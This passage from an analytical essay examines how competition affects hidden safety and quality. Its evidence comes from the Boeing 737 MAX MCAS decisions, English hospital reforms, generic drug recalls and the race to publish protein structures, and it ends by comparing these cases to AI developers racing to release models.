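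Boeing announced in July 2014 that pilots would not need a simulator course. The FAA provisionally agreed only in August 2016, and estimated that the computer-based course it approved would take about two hours. When some foreign airlines later asked for simulator training, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 argued against it and talked at least one of them out of it.

### How Boeing assessed and described MCAS

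In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will react within four seconds. Boeing recorded the slow reaction in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House committee found no evidence that the company told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots.

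The commercial motive is clearest in the notes of a 2013 meeting. Boeing employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to present it outside the company as an addition to the speed trim system, existing software that also adjusts the stabiliser. A related entry in Boeing's database listed cost as a reason, since every new term meant changes to manuals and training.

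On 30 March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. A few hours later the chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot did. After the redesign, Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if one or more components failed.

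Boeing showed a lack of effort when it failed to redo the analysis, and it withheld information when it removed MCAS from the manual. The omission also made flying more dangerous, because pilots were Boeing's main protection against a malfunction and most of them did not know the system existed.

### Safeguards that Boeing left out

Boeing rejected two safeguards and recorded its reasons at the time. One was a synthetic airspeed indicator, which an engineer proposed in 2013. The indicator calculates the aircraft's speed as a check on the measured speed, and Boeing's 787 already had one. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training.

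The other was a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots decide which of several warnings to handle first. Such systems had been common on new aircraft designs since 1982, and Boeing would have had to redesign the 737's alerts to meet current rules. But the rules allow exceptions for new versions of old aircraft when compliance is impractical. In an internal presentation in 2012, Boeing warned of "considerable program cost and schedule risk" and planned to argue that the safety benefit did not justify the expense. The FAA granted the exception. US accident investigators later stressed that several simultaneous alerts can make it harder for pilots to choose the right procedure, and some experts told the Seattle Times that the system might have reduced confusion on both flights.

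Boeing also dropped a proposed warning light for MCAS, saying an existing light covered the same failure. The proposed light would have come on when MCAS failed to activate, not when it activated wrongly, so it might not have helped much in the crashes. But it would at least have told pilots that the system existed.

The reliance on one sensor looks more like an engineering mistake. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In June 2016 another employee asked what would happen if the sensor gave a false reading, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do in either crash. Teal said that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS depended on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

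Boeing later fixed these problems in software. In its response to the Indonesian accident report, Boeing said that MCAS would activate only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and would never push harder than the pilots could counter with the control column. Every MAX already carried two sensors, so the cost of hardware can hardly explain why MCAS had not compared their readings before.

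A separate alert should have warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed. A software error disabled it on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020 and did not tell the FAA or its customers until after the Lion Air crash.

### How much was due to Airbus

There is strong evidence that Airbus changed Boeing's choice of aircraft. Albaugh dismissed re-engining the 737 in January 2011, but Boeing launched the project in August, six weeks after losing its hold on American Airlines. Airbus's effect on the later decisions is harder to isolate. Boeing would have wanted low costs and little retraining for any new version of the 737, even without a new rival. The House committee attributes the pressure on the programme to competition with the A320neo, but the notes and emails about MCAS mention costs, certification and training, not Airbus. The emails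 about the sensor are not about money. An engineer with more time might have checked the answer, but people also make such mistakes without competitive pressure.

Boeing disputes part of the account. In September 2020 it told the committee it had not hidden MCAS, saying that its employees had repeatedly named the system to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers and had described it as new. The committee accepts that the FAA knew MCAS existed, but objects to how Boeing described it. A review panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities similarly found that Boeing's information had reached separate FAA groups in fragments, which made it hard for anyone to see what the system could do. Boeing also said it had no obligation to share the simulator result, and the committee agrees that no rule required it to. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, testified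 that Boeing left MCAS out of the manual to avoid giving pilots more information than they could use. That may have been part of the reason, but the 2013 notes record a different one.

Other causes were in place before Airbus launched the A320neo. For more than 50 years the FAA has let manufacturers' own employees do some certification work on its behalf, and it expanded this system from 2005. It initially delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA approved the plan to present MCAS as an addition to speed trim. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. Delegation weakened the oversight that might have contained the commercial pressure on Boeing, although it did not create that pressure.

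A committee appointed by the transport secretary asked experts whether certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would have made it safer, and all of them said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect", because a new aircraft would have had to meet many newer safety rules. The engineer's argument is persuasive at least for the alerting system, which Boeing could leave out only because it had an exception.

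Many current and former employees blame Boeing's culture, which they say began to put finance ahead of engineering after a merger with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. The 787's history supports their view. The FAA was already finding faulty wiring on that aircraft in 2010, and regulators grounded it in 2013 after two battery fires. US accident investigators concluded that Boeing had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire and that the FAA had missed the omission. If Boeing made similar mistakes on the 787, which it designed before Airbus launched the A320neo, that launch cannot fully explain the mistakes on the MAX. Boeing also had the money for the testing it cut, since it spent $43.1 billion on buying back its own shares from 2013 to 2019.

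The crashes also had causes outside Boeing. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*) and blamed design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems (AP, 2019, *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*). A mechanic had fitted a faulty second-hand sensor the day before the crash. On the next flight, a third pilot in the cockpit worked out how to cut power to the stabiliser, but the captain did not record this in the maintenance log for the following crew. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, MCAS could cause 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the MAX keep flying.

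Boeing still acted on some dangers while under pressure. In May 2017, days before the first delivery, it suspended MAX flights because a supplier might have made defective engine parts. That problem was specific, and the pause lasted less than a week. The doubts about MCAS were vaguer, and acting on them could have put the training target for the whole programme at risk.

The risk to its reputation also gave Boeing a reason to be careful. By January 2020, Boeing estimated the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion, almost 50 times the most it could have owed Southwest. But fear of such a loss makes a company careful only if its decision-makers recognise the danger, and Teal said he did not know the facts that made MCAS dangerous.

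The MAX is good evidence of how competitive pressure can weaken safety work. Airbus's launch of the A320neo led Boeing to choose a design it could develop more quickly, and that design needed new software. A sales target then gave employees a reason to make the software sound minor, so the regulator examined it less closely and pilots did not learn about it. One case cannot show how often this happens. Investigators examined the MAX closely because two of them crashed at a time when fatal airline accidents had become rare, and nobody has searched the files of programmes that faced similar pressure and ended safely. Airbus also re-engined an old aircraft in response to competitors, so that choice alone does not show that a manufacturer has neglected safety.

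## English hospitals under two kinds of competition

Boeing's files show what its managers and engineers were thinking, but they cover one company and one aircraft. Hardly anyone recorded why English hospital managers acted as they did, but economists can compare more than a hundred hospitals before and after the rules changed. The National Health Service (NHS), which is tax-funded and free to patients, has twice made its hospitals compete. From 1991 to 1997 they bargained over price, and outsiders knew little about the quality of their care. From 2006 the government fixed the prices and published more about quality. In the first period, hospitals with more rivals had more deaths among heart-attack patients. In the second, death rates fell faster at hospitals with more rivals than at other hospitals.

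### Bargaining over price, 1991–97

Before 1991, local health authorities both paid for hospitals and ran them. The first reform turned hospitals into separate public bodies that had to win yearly contracts from the health authorities or from family doctors with their own budgets. Patients had little say. Propper (2018), in *Competition in health care*, explains that the contracts set price and volume, and that waiting time was usually the only aspect of quality they covered. Buyers could find out how long patients waited for an operation, but not how many heart-attack patients died. The government first published hospitals' death rates in 1999, two years after it had abandoned the market.

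Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, used heart-attack deaths to judge how competition had affected care. In an earlier version of the study, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003) based their measures of competition on the number of hospitals within 30 minutes' drive. Those numbers changed little during the 1990s, but the pressure to compete changed a lot because the government promoted competition until 1995, played it down in 1996 and 1997, and then actively discouraged it. While the government promoted competition, a hospital with ten neighbours faced pressure that a hospital with none did not. If poverty or some other lasting feature of big cities had caused extra deaths, the gap in death rates between the two hospitals should have been about as wide in 1999 as in 1995.

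The gap in death rates between the most and least competitive areas was widest around 1995, when competition was strongest. Over the whole period, the harm from competition outweighed the lives saved by better technology. Competition also shortened waiting times. Propper and colleagues conclude that hospitals in competitive areas cut unmeasured quality to improve the waiting times that buyers could see. The rule for price and quality predicts this result when buyers can judge one kind of quality but not another.

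But the conclusion about effort is inferred from outcomes, since nobody traced nurses, beds or money moving from emergency care to planned operations. Propper and colleagues also concede that hospitals may have improved other services for which buyers were more willing to switch hospitals, in which case competition could have raised overall quality.

The size of the harm is uncertain too. In their first study of this market, which compared about 200 hospitals in 1995–98, Propper and colleagues estimated that a hospital at the 75th percentile of competition had a heart attack death rate about 0.9 percentage points higher than one at the 25th percentile. The average rate was 19%. They call the difference small because it is about a fifth of the typical variation between hospitals. But the average hospital treated more than 300 heart attacks a year, so the difference amounts to nearly three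 deaths per hospital per year. The study may also have missed the market's peak, since its data begin just as the government was losing interest in competition.

Other researchers doubted that the market was strong enough to do much good or harm. *Does competition between hospitals improve clinical quality?* (Bevan and Skellern, 2011) describes a major evaluation that found little measurable change and attributed this to weak incentives and tight constraints. Hospitals could not keep a surplus from one year to the next, so their managers gained little by winning extra business. But margins were very thin, and the government treated a deficit as a sign of bad management. Fear of a deficit may have been enough to make managers economise on care that no contract mentioned.

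This is probably the closest evidence from older industries to the worry about AI developers. The hospitals competed on price and speed, and their customers could not see how safe the care was. Unlike the airline studies, this evidence also measures a serious harm that happened often enough to track. Nearly one in five heart-attack patients died, so a change in care showed up in the death rate within a few years.

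### Fixed prices and patient choice from 2006

The second reform changed what a hospital could gain by competing. From January 2006, family doctors had to offer patients who needed planned treatment a choice of hospitals, initially about five. The government set a price for each procedure, so a hospital could not attract patients by charging less, and its income depended on how many came. By 2006 these fixed-price payments made up more than 60% of hospital income. A public website with figures on waiting times, infections and deaths followed in 2007. Hospitals that performed well could also earn the right to keep their surpluses.

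In *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011) examined the records of 433,325 heart-attack patients from 2002 to 2008. The reform took effect across England at once, so they compared areas with strong and weak competition between hospitals. They measured competition as the natural logarithm of the number of equally sized hospitals that would make a market as concentrated as the real one. A monopoly scores 0, and four equal hospitals score about 1.4.

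Death rates were already falling throughout the country, from 15.6% in 2002 to 12.0% in 2008. Cooper and colleagues therefore tested whether the fall sped up after mid-2006, and whether it sped up more where competition was stronger. Before the reform, the death rate fell at about the same speed in both kinds of area. Afterwards, each extra point on the index made it fall faster by about 0.14 percentage points per quarter. A standard deviation, a typical difference between areas, was 0.56 points, which is roughly the difference between four equal hospitals and seven. The yearly effect of that difference is

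0.14 × 0.56 × 4 ≈ 0.31 percentage points

Over two and a half years, this adds up to about three-quarters of a percentage point, a meaningful gain given that an average of about 14% of patients died over the period. The result held for several other measures of competition, and further tests suggested that it did not simply reflect differences between cities and the countryside.

In *Death by Market Power*, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2011) compared hospitals in 2003 and 2007 and reached a similar answer. Propper had also led the studies that found harm in the 1990s. Before the reform, hospitals in less concentrated markets still had higher death rates, but by 2007 their rates were lower. After adjusting for differences between patients and hospitals, the team estimated that a market 10% more concentrated on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index had a heart-attack death rate 2.46% higher,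 or about a third of a percentage point, and a death rate from all causes about 0.7% higher. Patients in less concentrated markets also went home slightly sooner, and their hospitals did not spend more.

Gaynor and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2001 and 2003, before patients had a choice, and found no effect, which supports the assumption of parallel trends. They also found that hospitals with low death rates before the reform gained more patients after it than those with high rates, so patients or their doctors seem to have responded to quality. The effect on heart-attack deaths shrank by about 45% when the team included hospitals that treated few heart attacks and gave them less weight, but it remained statistically significant.

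Most local markets changed only slightly, so the total benefit was modest. The average concentration index fell by 118 points, or less than 3%. Gaynor and colleagues estimated that this saved 3,354 years of life, worth about £227 million, at a time when the NHS spent about £100 billion a year. Bevan and Skellern report a higher estimate from the same research, about 4,800 years of life saved annually.

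The two teams' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both used the same national hospital records. A separate programme to improve heart care was also under way. Bevan and Skellern point out that competition looked more beneficial when Gaynor and colleagues tried to account for this programme. It had increased the use of clot-dissolving drugs mainly in rural areas, where hospitals had few rivals, so it would have narrowed the gap between those hospitals and the ones facing more competition.

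### Patients who could not choose

Critics of both studies raised the more basic objection that heart-attack patients don't compare hospitals. An ambulance usually takes them to the nearest suitable one, and the reform gave patients a choice only for planned treatment. Bevan and Skellern therefore say it is unclear why competition should have reduced these deaths.

Cooper and colleagues see it as an advantage for measurement that heart-attack patients don't choose their hospital. A hospital can make its results for hip operations look better by accepting healthier patients, but it has to treat the heart-attack patients who arrive. Their survival also depends on fast, skilled care, and a death is hard to hide or redefine. Cooper and colleagues argue that care improved because competition for patients seeking planned treatment led hospitals to improve their management generally, which also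 helped patients who had not chosen to be there.

A study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which both Cooper and colleagues and Bevan and Skellern describe, provides some evidence for this argument. Governments avoid closing hospitals in closely contested constituencies, so those areas have more hospitals for reasons unrelated to their quality. Bloom's team used this pattern to estimate that one more rival improved a hospital's management score considerably and cut heart-attack deaths by 9.5%. Bevan and Skellern suggest that a hospital safe from closure may instead be better run because its staff can plan ahead, whether or not it has rivals.

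They find it equally plausible that managers busy attracting planned patients would neglect emergencies, as seems to have happened in the 1990s. They think the safest conclusion is that giving planned patients a choice did not reduce quality in the rest of the hospital.

A hospital's heart-attack death rate is also a poor guide to the quality of its other care. Cooper and colleagues report a correlation of 0.33 between hospitals' heart-attack death rates and their overall death rates. Propper's review cites a comparison of 16 quality indicators in which no pair had a correlation above 0.32 and some were negatively correlated. Bevan and Skellern found no significant relationship between hospitals' death rates and how much patients said they had benefited from hernia and hip operations.

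Studies of planned operations test the reform more directly, and their results are less favourable. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2020), in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, found that after the reform, public hospitals with more rivals provided worse hip and knee replacements and made patients wait longer. The likely reason is that the fixed price did not cover the cost of these operations, so hospitals had no reason to attract more patients for them. Hospitals lost less money on heart bypass surgery, where competition had no clear effect.

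Losses on each operation explain these results better than another possible explanation, that hospitals again moved effort towards what the public could see. The new website showed death rates, but patients' own reports on their hip and knee operations did not exist until 2009. Timofeyev, Goldenova and colleagues (2024) mention in *The Impact of Hospital Competition on the Quality of Care in Europe* that if patients judge a whole hospital by its emergency death rate, managers may improve emergency care and let planned operations get worse. But waiting times for hip and knee operations were also public, and they got longer.

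Later data also weaken the original finding. Timofeyev and colleagues describe a study by Moscelli's team that followed emergency patients from 2002 to 2010. It found slightly fewer deaths from hip fractures after the reform in areas with more competition, but no statistically significant change in deaths from heart attacks or strokes. The second reform is therefore stronger evidence that competition need not damage hidden quality than that competition reliably improves it.

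### Profitable prices and published quality

Fixed prices may not explain why the two reforms had different results, because much else had changed by 2006. NHS budgets were growing by about 5% a year, after slow growth in the 1990s. Inspectors now checked the quality of care, which no outside regulator had done during the first reform, so hospitals faced something closer to a minimum safety standard. Patients could choose their hospital, and hospitals could earn the right to keep a surplus. Propper writes that researchers cannot yet say how much each part of the package contributed. Other countries combined these rules differently, which helps to separate the effects of price and publication.

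Medicare, the US government's insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals fixed prices. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan studied its heart-attack patients from 1985 to 1994 and found more deaths where hospitals had less competition, particularly in the 1990s, as Wuebker (2022) recounts in *Ways to Improve Hospital Quality*. Gaynor and colleagues calculate from those results that moving from the most concentrated quarter of markets to the least concentrated would lower the death rate by 3.37 percentage points. Their figure for England is similar, at 3.61 points.

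Gautam Gowrisankaran and Robert Town used similar methods in the Los Angeles area and found nearly the opposite. More competition for Medicare patients was associated with more deaths from heart attacks and pneumonia, while more competition for members of health maintenance organisations (private plans that limit which hospitals their members can use) was associated with fewer. Medicare pays hospitals fixed prices, so its patients should have benefited if fixed prices were enough to make competition safe.

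According to Cooper and colleagues, Gowrisankaran and Town explain this by Medicare paying Californian hospitals less than it cost to treat these patients. Such losses remove the incentive to compete on quality, as they seem to have done for English hip and knee replacements. Timofeyev and colleagues describe a study of a 2001 Norwegian reform that let patients choose their hospital. In more competitive areas, deaths from heart attacks and from all causes fell, but readmissions rose. These effects were stronger where the fixed price was higher. The profit on each patient therefore seems to matter more than whether the government sets the price.

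Recent European research is mostly favourable to competition. Of the 14 studies from 2015 to 2024 that Timofeyev and colleagues reviewed, eight linked competition to better care, one linked it to worse care, two had mixed results and three found no effect. This count is only a rough guide, because the studies measured different things and not all could separate competition from other differences between places. For example, *Impact of interhospital competition on mortality of patients* (Goro, Challine and colleagues, 2024) followed about 150,000 people who had surgery for bowel cancer in France, where prices are fixed. The odds of dying within 30 days were 31% lower at hospitals with nine or more competitors nearby than at those with one or none. But the study compared hospitals in a single period, so those with many competitors may have had better surgeons for reasons unrelated to competition.

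Some evidence on the effects of publishing hospital quality data comes from Germany and Italy. A study in the European review linked competition to fewer deaths from stroke after Germany first published hospital performance figures in 2008. In Lombardy, in northern Italy, regional authorities rank hospitals every year but show the rankings only to hospital managers. One study there found no link between competition and a combined measure of deaths and readmissions, perhaps because patients could not tell which hospitals were better.

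Another study in Lombardy complicates this explanation, because it found that hospitals responded to each other's quality even when they were too far apart to compete for the same patients. Managers may have cared about their hospitals' rankings, which the public could not see. If so, comparing hospitals' performance privately could encourage better care even if patients never see the results.

The Netherlands is an exception to the idea that free prices make competition harmful. Dutch hospitals could negotiate prices for cataract, tonsil and bladder-tumour treatment between 2008 and 2011. Those in more competitive markets had better quality scores for cataracts and bladder tumours, with no clear difference for tonsils. A national transparency programme had defined the indicators behind these scores, so hospitals knew which parts of their care outsiders would measure. The study cannot show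 whether unmeasured care got better or worse.

Chinese hospitals work under nearly the opposite conditions. The government regulates most prices, but the public lacks reliable data on hospital quality. In *Does Hospital Competition Harm Inpatient Quality?*, Lin, Cai and colleagues (2018) studied about 91,000 admissions in Shanxi province from 2015 to 2017. They used the same kind of logarithmic index as Cooper and colleagues, on which one extra point means about 2.7 times as many equal-sized hospitals. Each extra point roughly doubled a pneumonia patient's odds of dying in hospital, but had no statistically significant effect for heart attack patients.

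Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneous effects of hospital competition on inpatient quality*, found a similar pattern among 561,429 patients in Sichuan province. More competition was associated with more deaths from pneumonia and chronic lung disease, but had no clear association with deaths from heart attacks or the two main kinds of stroke. Heart-attack patients in competitive areas were less likely to have an unplanned readmission.

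In both provinces, the extra deaths were among patients who usually have time to choose a hospital. Choice would normally give hospitals a reason to provide better care, but these patients could judge hospitals by little except what they could see. Lin and colleagues explain that Chinese hospitals gain a higher official grade largely through size and equipment, and that patients prefer highly graded hospitals. A hospital under pressure may therefore buy scanners and add beds while neglecting routine care. Neither study observed this shift, but it would resemble what seems to have happened in England in the 1990s, even though Chinese prices were regulated.

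The way hospitals earn money may have added to the harm. Lu and colleagues note that most Chinese hospitals charge for each service and must support themselves financially, which may lead them to put income before quality. But the pattern may also arise because seriously ill patients in China often travel to large city hospitals, which have many rivals nearby. Both studies adjusted for patients' other illnesses, but hospital records may not fully capture how sick someone is on arrival. Unlike the English studies, neither followed hospitals through a change in the rules, so they are weaker evidence that competition caused the deaths.

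## Drugs: generic competition and recalls, and the race to publish protein structures

Patients know even less about the quality of a generic drug, a copy of a medicine whose patent has run out, than about the quality of a hospital. A badly made pill can look just like a good one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't reveal which factory made which generic, according to The Medical Republic's *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks*. Generic makers sell nearly identical products and compete largely on price, so if competition damages hidden quality anywhere, it should do so here.

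### Fixed recipes and falling prices

Before 1984, every drug sold in the US had to go through long and expensive clinical trials. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 gave generic copies a shorter route to approval. A generic maker has to show that its drug is equivalent to the original in characteristics such as dose, strength and the way patients take it, but doesn't have to repeat the trials. Ball, Shah and Wowak (2018), in *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry*, studied what happened to manufacturing quality as generics multiplied. A firm can't change what is in the drug, but it has a lot of freedom in how it makes the drug. For example, the FDA requires firms to train their workers but doesn't specify how rigorously.

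Generic copies lower drug prices by 15% to 40% in markets with three to five competitors and by 60% to 90% in markets with ten or more, according to a review of earlier studies by ASPE, the policy research office of the US health department. As the price approaches the cost of making the drug, the firm loses less profit on each sale lost to defects, so by the rule for price and quality it has less reason to spend money preventing defects.

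### Serious recalls and avoidable ones

Ball and colleagues studied 939 recalls by 64 firms from 2002 to 2014. They measured competition with the Orange Book, the FDA's yearly list of approved drugs, which records whether each drug was approved through the full route or the generic one. The list shows how many approved equivalents a firm's products face, but it doesn't include sales or prices, so it measures competitive pressure only indirectly.

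The FDA sorts recalls by severity. Class 1 and Class 2 recalls cover defects that can kill people or cause harm that treatment can reverse (Roddel, 2018, *Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry may put patients at serious health risk*). Class 3 covers lesser problems, such as minor labelling errors. Ball notes in The Conversation that firms issue nearly all medical recalls voluntarily. But managers have little real choice when they learn that a drug is contaminated, though they can often let a slightly wrong label go.

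Where competition was greater, serious recalls were more common and minor ones less common. Ball and colleagues suspect that firms under pressure made worse drugs and also kept quiet about defects when they could. If so, the two effects would push the total number of recalls in opposite directions. For example, if a firm went from 10 serious and 20 minor recalls to 12 serious and 16 minor, it would look safer because its total would fall from 30 to 28.

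The evidence that firms left minor defects unannounced is weaker than the evidence that they manufactured badly, because nobody counted the minor defects that managers knew about and did not announce. Firms in crowded markets may have made fewer labelling mistakes, though it would be odd for their labelling to improve while everything else got worse. The recall classes also mix severity with discretion, since managers have little choice about announcing serious defects. Customer complaints might help settle this, because they reach the FDA whether or not the firm announces a recall. Wowak suggested that the agency look more closely at complaints about firms in competitive markets, though to catch defects, not to test this theory.

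Researchers have also had to infer how competition led to bad drugs. Drug Discovery and Development's *Price Competition for Generic Drugs Linked to Increase in Manufacturing-Related Recalls* (2018) quotes Shah suggesting that firms may cut labour costs, hire less experienced people, service equipment less often or buy cheaper ingredients. These explanations are plausible and close to what Mazzeo and Savage describe at airlines, but the study had data on approvals and recalls, not payrolls or maintenance. Ball later wrote in The Conversation that competition causes firms to cut corners, which is a stronger claim than the association the study found. The data also begin 18 years after the Hatch-Waxman Act, so they can't show what the industry was like before it.

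### Later evidence on factories, inspections and shortages

Conti and Berndt (2019), in *Four Facts Concerning Competition in U.S. Generic Prescription Drug Markets*, found that competition was strongest among the oldest generics and weakest among the newest. If price competition harms quality by thinning margins, older generics should have more quality problems than newer ones.

Joon Noh, Ball and three others traced where generics sold in the US were made and compared reports of serious harm to patients, including hospital stays and deaths. *Generic drugs from India linked to more severe adverse events* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2025) reports that mature generics from India had a 54% higher rate of such events than equivalent drugs from the US, after adjusting for sales volume. The mature drugs accounted for the whole difference between the countries, and the researchers point out that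 firms try hardest to save money on these drugs.

This gives the 2018 finding limited support. Ball worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent. American factories making the same older drugs sell into the same low-priced market, apparently with less harm, so price pressure can't be the whole explanation. It may do more damage where labour, suppliers or supervision differ.

Direct tests of the drugs give a different impression. *Quality Testing of Difficult-to-Make Prescription Pharmaceutical Products Marketed in the US* (2020) reports the FDA's own tests of hard-to-make drugs it had bought. Some American-made generics were about as consistent as those from Indian and other Asian makers, or slightly less so. The sample did not represent the whole market, and hard-to-make drugs are not necessarily old and cheap, so both results can be right. Still, a factory's country is clearly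 a poor proxy for its quality. The relationship between the two was difficult to study until recently. Ball (2025) told a US Senate committee that researchers had neglected the quality of generics largely because they could not find out where the drugs came from.

Inspections could in principle keep safety above a minimum level, if inspectors notice what is wrong. In The Conversation, Ball describes a 2017 study with Shah and Enno Siemsen of the ratings that FDA inspectors give to plants, apparently ones that make medical devices. The ratings predicted later recalls only when the inspector had never visited the plant before, and even one earlier visit made the ratings less accurate. Ball estimates that sending a new inspector each time would cost the FDA less than $1 million a year.

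Research on drug shortages complicates the idea that more competition is dangerous. *Quality Testing* cites an estimate that manufacturing and quality problems contribute to nearly two-thirds of shortages, which fits the worry about thin margins. But a firm that can't make money on a drug can stop making it rather than make it badly. Hospital and industry staff interviewed for *Stakeholder Perspectives on the Structural Causes of Drug Shortages in Korea* (2026) said that low prices led firms to produce some essential drugs in one batch a year, or to stop producing them. *Competition in International Generic Drug Markets* (2024) finds that most generic markets had too few makers, and recommends more competition so that one firm's failure doesn't leave patients without treatment.

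Quality failures also reduce competition. Between 2005 and 2009, the FDA found violations at six generic makers, which then withdrew large numbers of products. *The Effect of Market Exit* (Metcalf and Olson, 2016) used these withdrawals and found that a surviving firm raised its prices substantially when it was left as the only seller. This is mildly reassuring for the recall study, because if bad quality drives firms out, crowded markets should look better than they are. That probably makes the link between competition and recalls look weaker than it is, rather than creating it.

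### How long to work before publishing

Drug makers undercut one another on price, whereas an AI lab close to a launch worries that a rival will launch first. Scientists have the same worry about publishing. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied the race to publish among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules.

Until recently, nearly all of them used X-rays. The scientist first has to get the protein to form crystals, which is slow and depends a good deal on luck. An X-ray beam passing through the crystal leaves a pattern of spots. The scientist uses these to build a model of where the atoms are, then adjusts the model until it fits the data. Better crystals give sharper data and more time on the model gives a closer fit, so the scientist has to decide when the result is good enough.

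Hill and Stein describe that decision with a model of two rivals, neither of whom can see how far the other has got. Let m be the time a scientist spends on a project and Q(m) the quality of the result, which rises with time but ever more slowly. P is the project's promise, meaning how much a perfect answer would be worth. The first team to publish gets a share θ₁ of the value and the other gets a smaller share θ₂. If π is the chance of being first and r the rate at which waiting reduces the reward, the scientist chooses m to maximise

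e^(−rm) · P · Q(m) · [π·θ₁ + (1 − π)·θ₂]

At the best m, the percentage gain in quality from a little more work equals the percentage lost by waiting plus the percentage of expected credit lost because a rival may publish in the meantime.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a protein structure still received citations, but 21% fewer. Suppose being beaten reduces a scientist's credit by the same 21%, and another month would improve the work by 3% while the delay itself would lose 0.5%. If the month adds 10 percentage points to the risk of being beaten, expected credit falls by about 2.1%. The total loss is 2.6%, which is less than the 3% gain, so the scientist keeps working. If a rival looks more likely and the month adds 15 points, the total loss is nearly 3.7%, and it is better to publish now.

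P multiplies everything equally, so it has no direct effect on this choice. But promising projects attract more rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will do their most careless work on the questions they consider most important.

### Measuring promise and haste

Testing this prediction requires a measure of promise that doesn't depend on how well the work turned out. Hill and Stein estimated each structure's citations in its first three years using only what a scientist could have known at the start, such as the type of protein, the organism and gene it came from, and the number of earlier papers about it. The estimates explain only about 18% of the variation in citations, but they separate the sought-after proteins from the obscure ones.

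Quality is unusually easy to measure in this field. Scientists deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which calculates or checks several quality scores itself. Hill and Stein combined three: how fine a detail the X-ray data can show, how well the model fits the tenth of the data that the scientist set aside while building it, and how many parts of the protein bend at implausible angles. The archive also records when the scientist collected the X-ray data and when they deposited the structure. That interval excludes the time spent growing the crystals, so Hill and Stein treat their results on time more cautiously than those on quality.

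Hill and Stein compared structures at the 90th percentile of promise with those at the 10th. About 6% of the unpromising structures were in a race, meaning that a second team had already deposited the same structure by the time the first team's came out. The share was nearly four percentage points higher for the promising ones. Scientists finished the promising structures about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years, and these structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. The drop in quality was somewhat smaller but still present among projects led by the same person, which suggests that careless scientists being drawn to famous proteins may not fully explain it.

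Promising proteins may be harder to map. Adjusting for the size of the molecule, a good predictor of difficulty, reduced the estimate by only about 10%, but size doesn't capture everything that makes a protein hard. Hill and Stein also looked at teams with less reason to race. Since the early 2000s, publicly funded "structural genomics" groups have tried to map as many kinds of protein as possible. They publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four-fifths for other teams. If promising proteins are harder to map, they should be harder for these groups too.

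The quality of the groups' work also fell as promise rose, but much less steeply. The two kinds of team did about equally well on unpromising proteins, and the groups did better where rivalry was strongest. Hill and Stein subtract one slope from the other and attribute the remaining loss of 0.4 standard deviations to competition. They consider this estimate conservative because the groups may have felt some rivalry too.

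The structural genomics groups were more than a year faster than everyone else on average, and their work was at least as good. They saved time mostly by not writing papers. A short interval indicated haste only when a team took less time than it would have taken on a project without rivals. Similarly, if two AI developers have different methods and staff, a shorter testing window at one of them is not by itself evidence of haste.

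Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. They randomly told some that another team was almost certainly working on it and others that probably nobody was. Those told of a rival expected to take 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. But their index of the checks they said they would do before submitting was only 3.4% lower. The more substantial checks, repeating the main experiment and running extra ones, fell by 5% to 10%. Answers from more than 8,000 scientists in several fields were mostly similar. People may well exaggerate how careful they would be, but if the answers are accurate, a schedule can shrink by a third while scientists still do most of the checks, faster or in parallel.

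### How far this resembles a race between AI labs

Structural biology is a better analogy for an AI launch than generic drugs are. In both, teams must choose between doing more work on a nearly finished product and releasing it before a rival does. The most valuable projects attract the most rivals, and no team knows exactly how far along the others are. Scientists rushed even though second place still earned most of the credit that first place did, so a race can do damage without being winner-take-all.

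In one way, the scientists had less opportunity to skimp than an AI lab has. Experts can look up the quality of a protein structure, and since 2013 the archive has automatically checked every X-ray structure before accepting it. No neutral body scores every AI model's safety testing in this way.

In the early days of structural biology, a team that had grown crystals of a protein could announce it, and others would usually leave that protein alone. The team could then take its time over the work that most needed care. This custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer, and scientists became secretive. Some journals have since tried to reduce the penalty for finishing second by promising to treat a paper fairly even if a rival has just published the same result.

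The pressure on AI developers is timed differently, however. A scientist hurries because a rival might publish, and once the rival does, the race for priority is over. An AI developer whose rival has just launched keeps losing customers until it responds, so the pressure may be strongest after the rival's release. Hill and Stein's data don't cover that situation.

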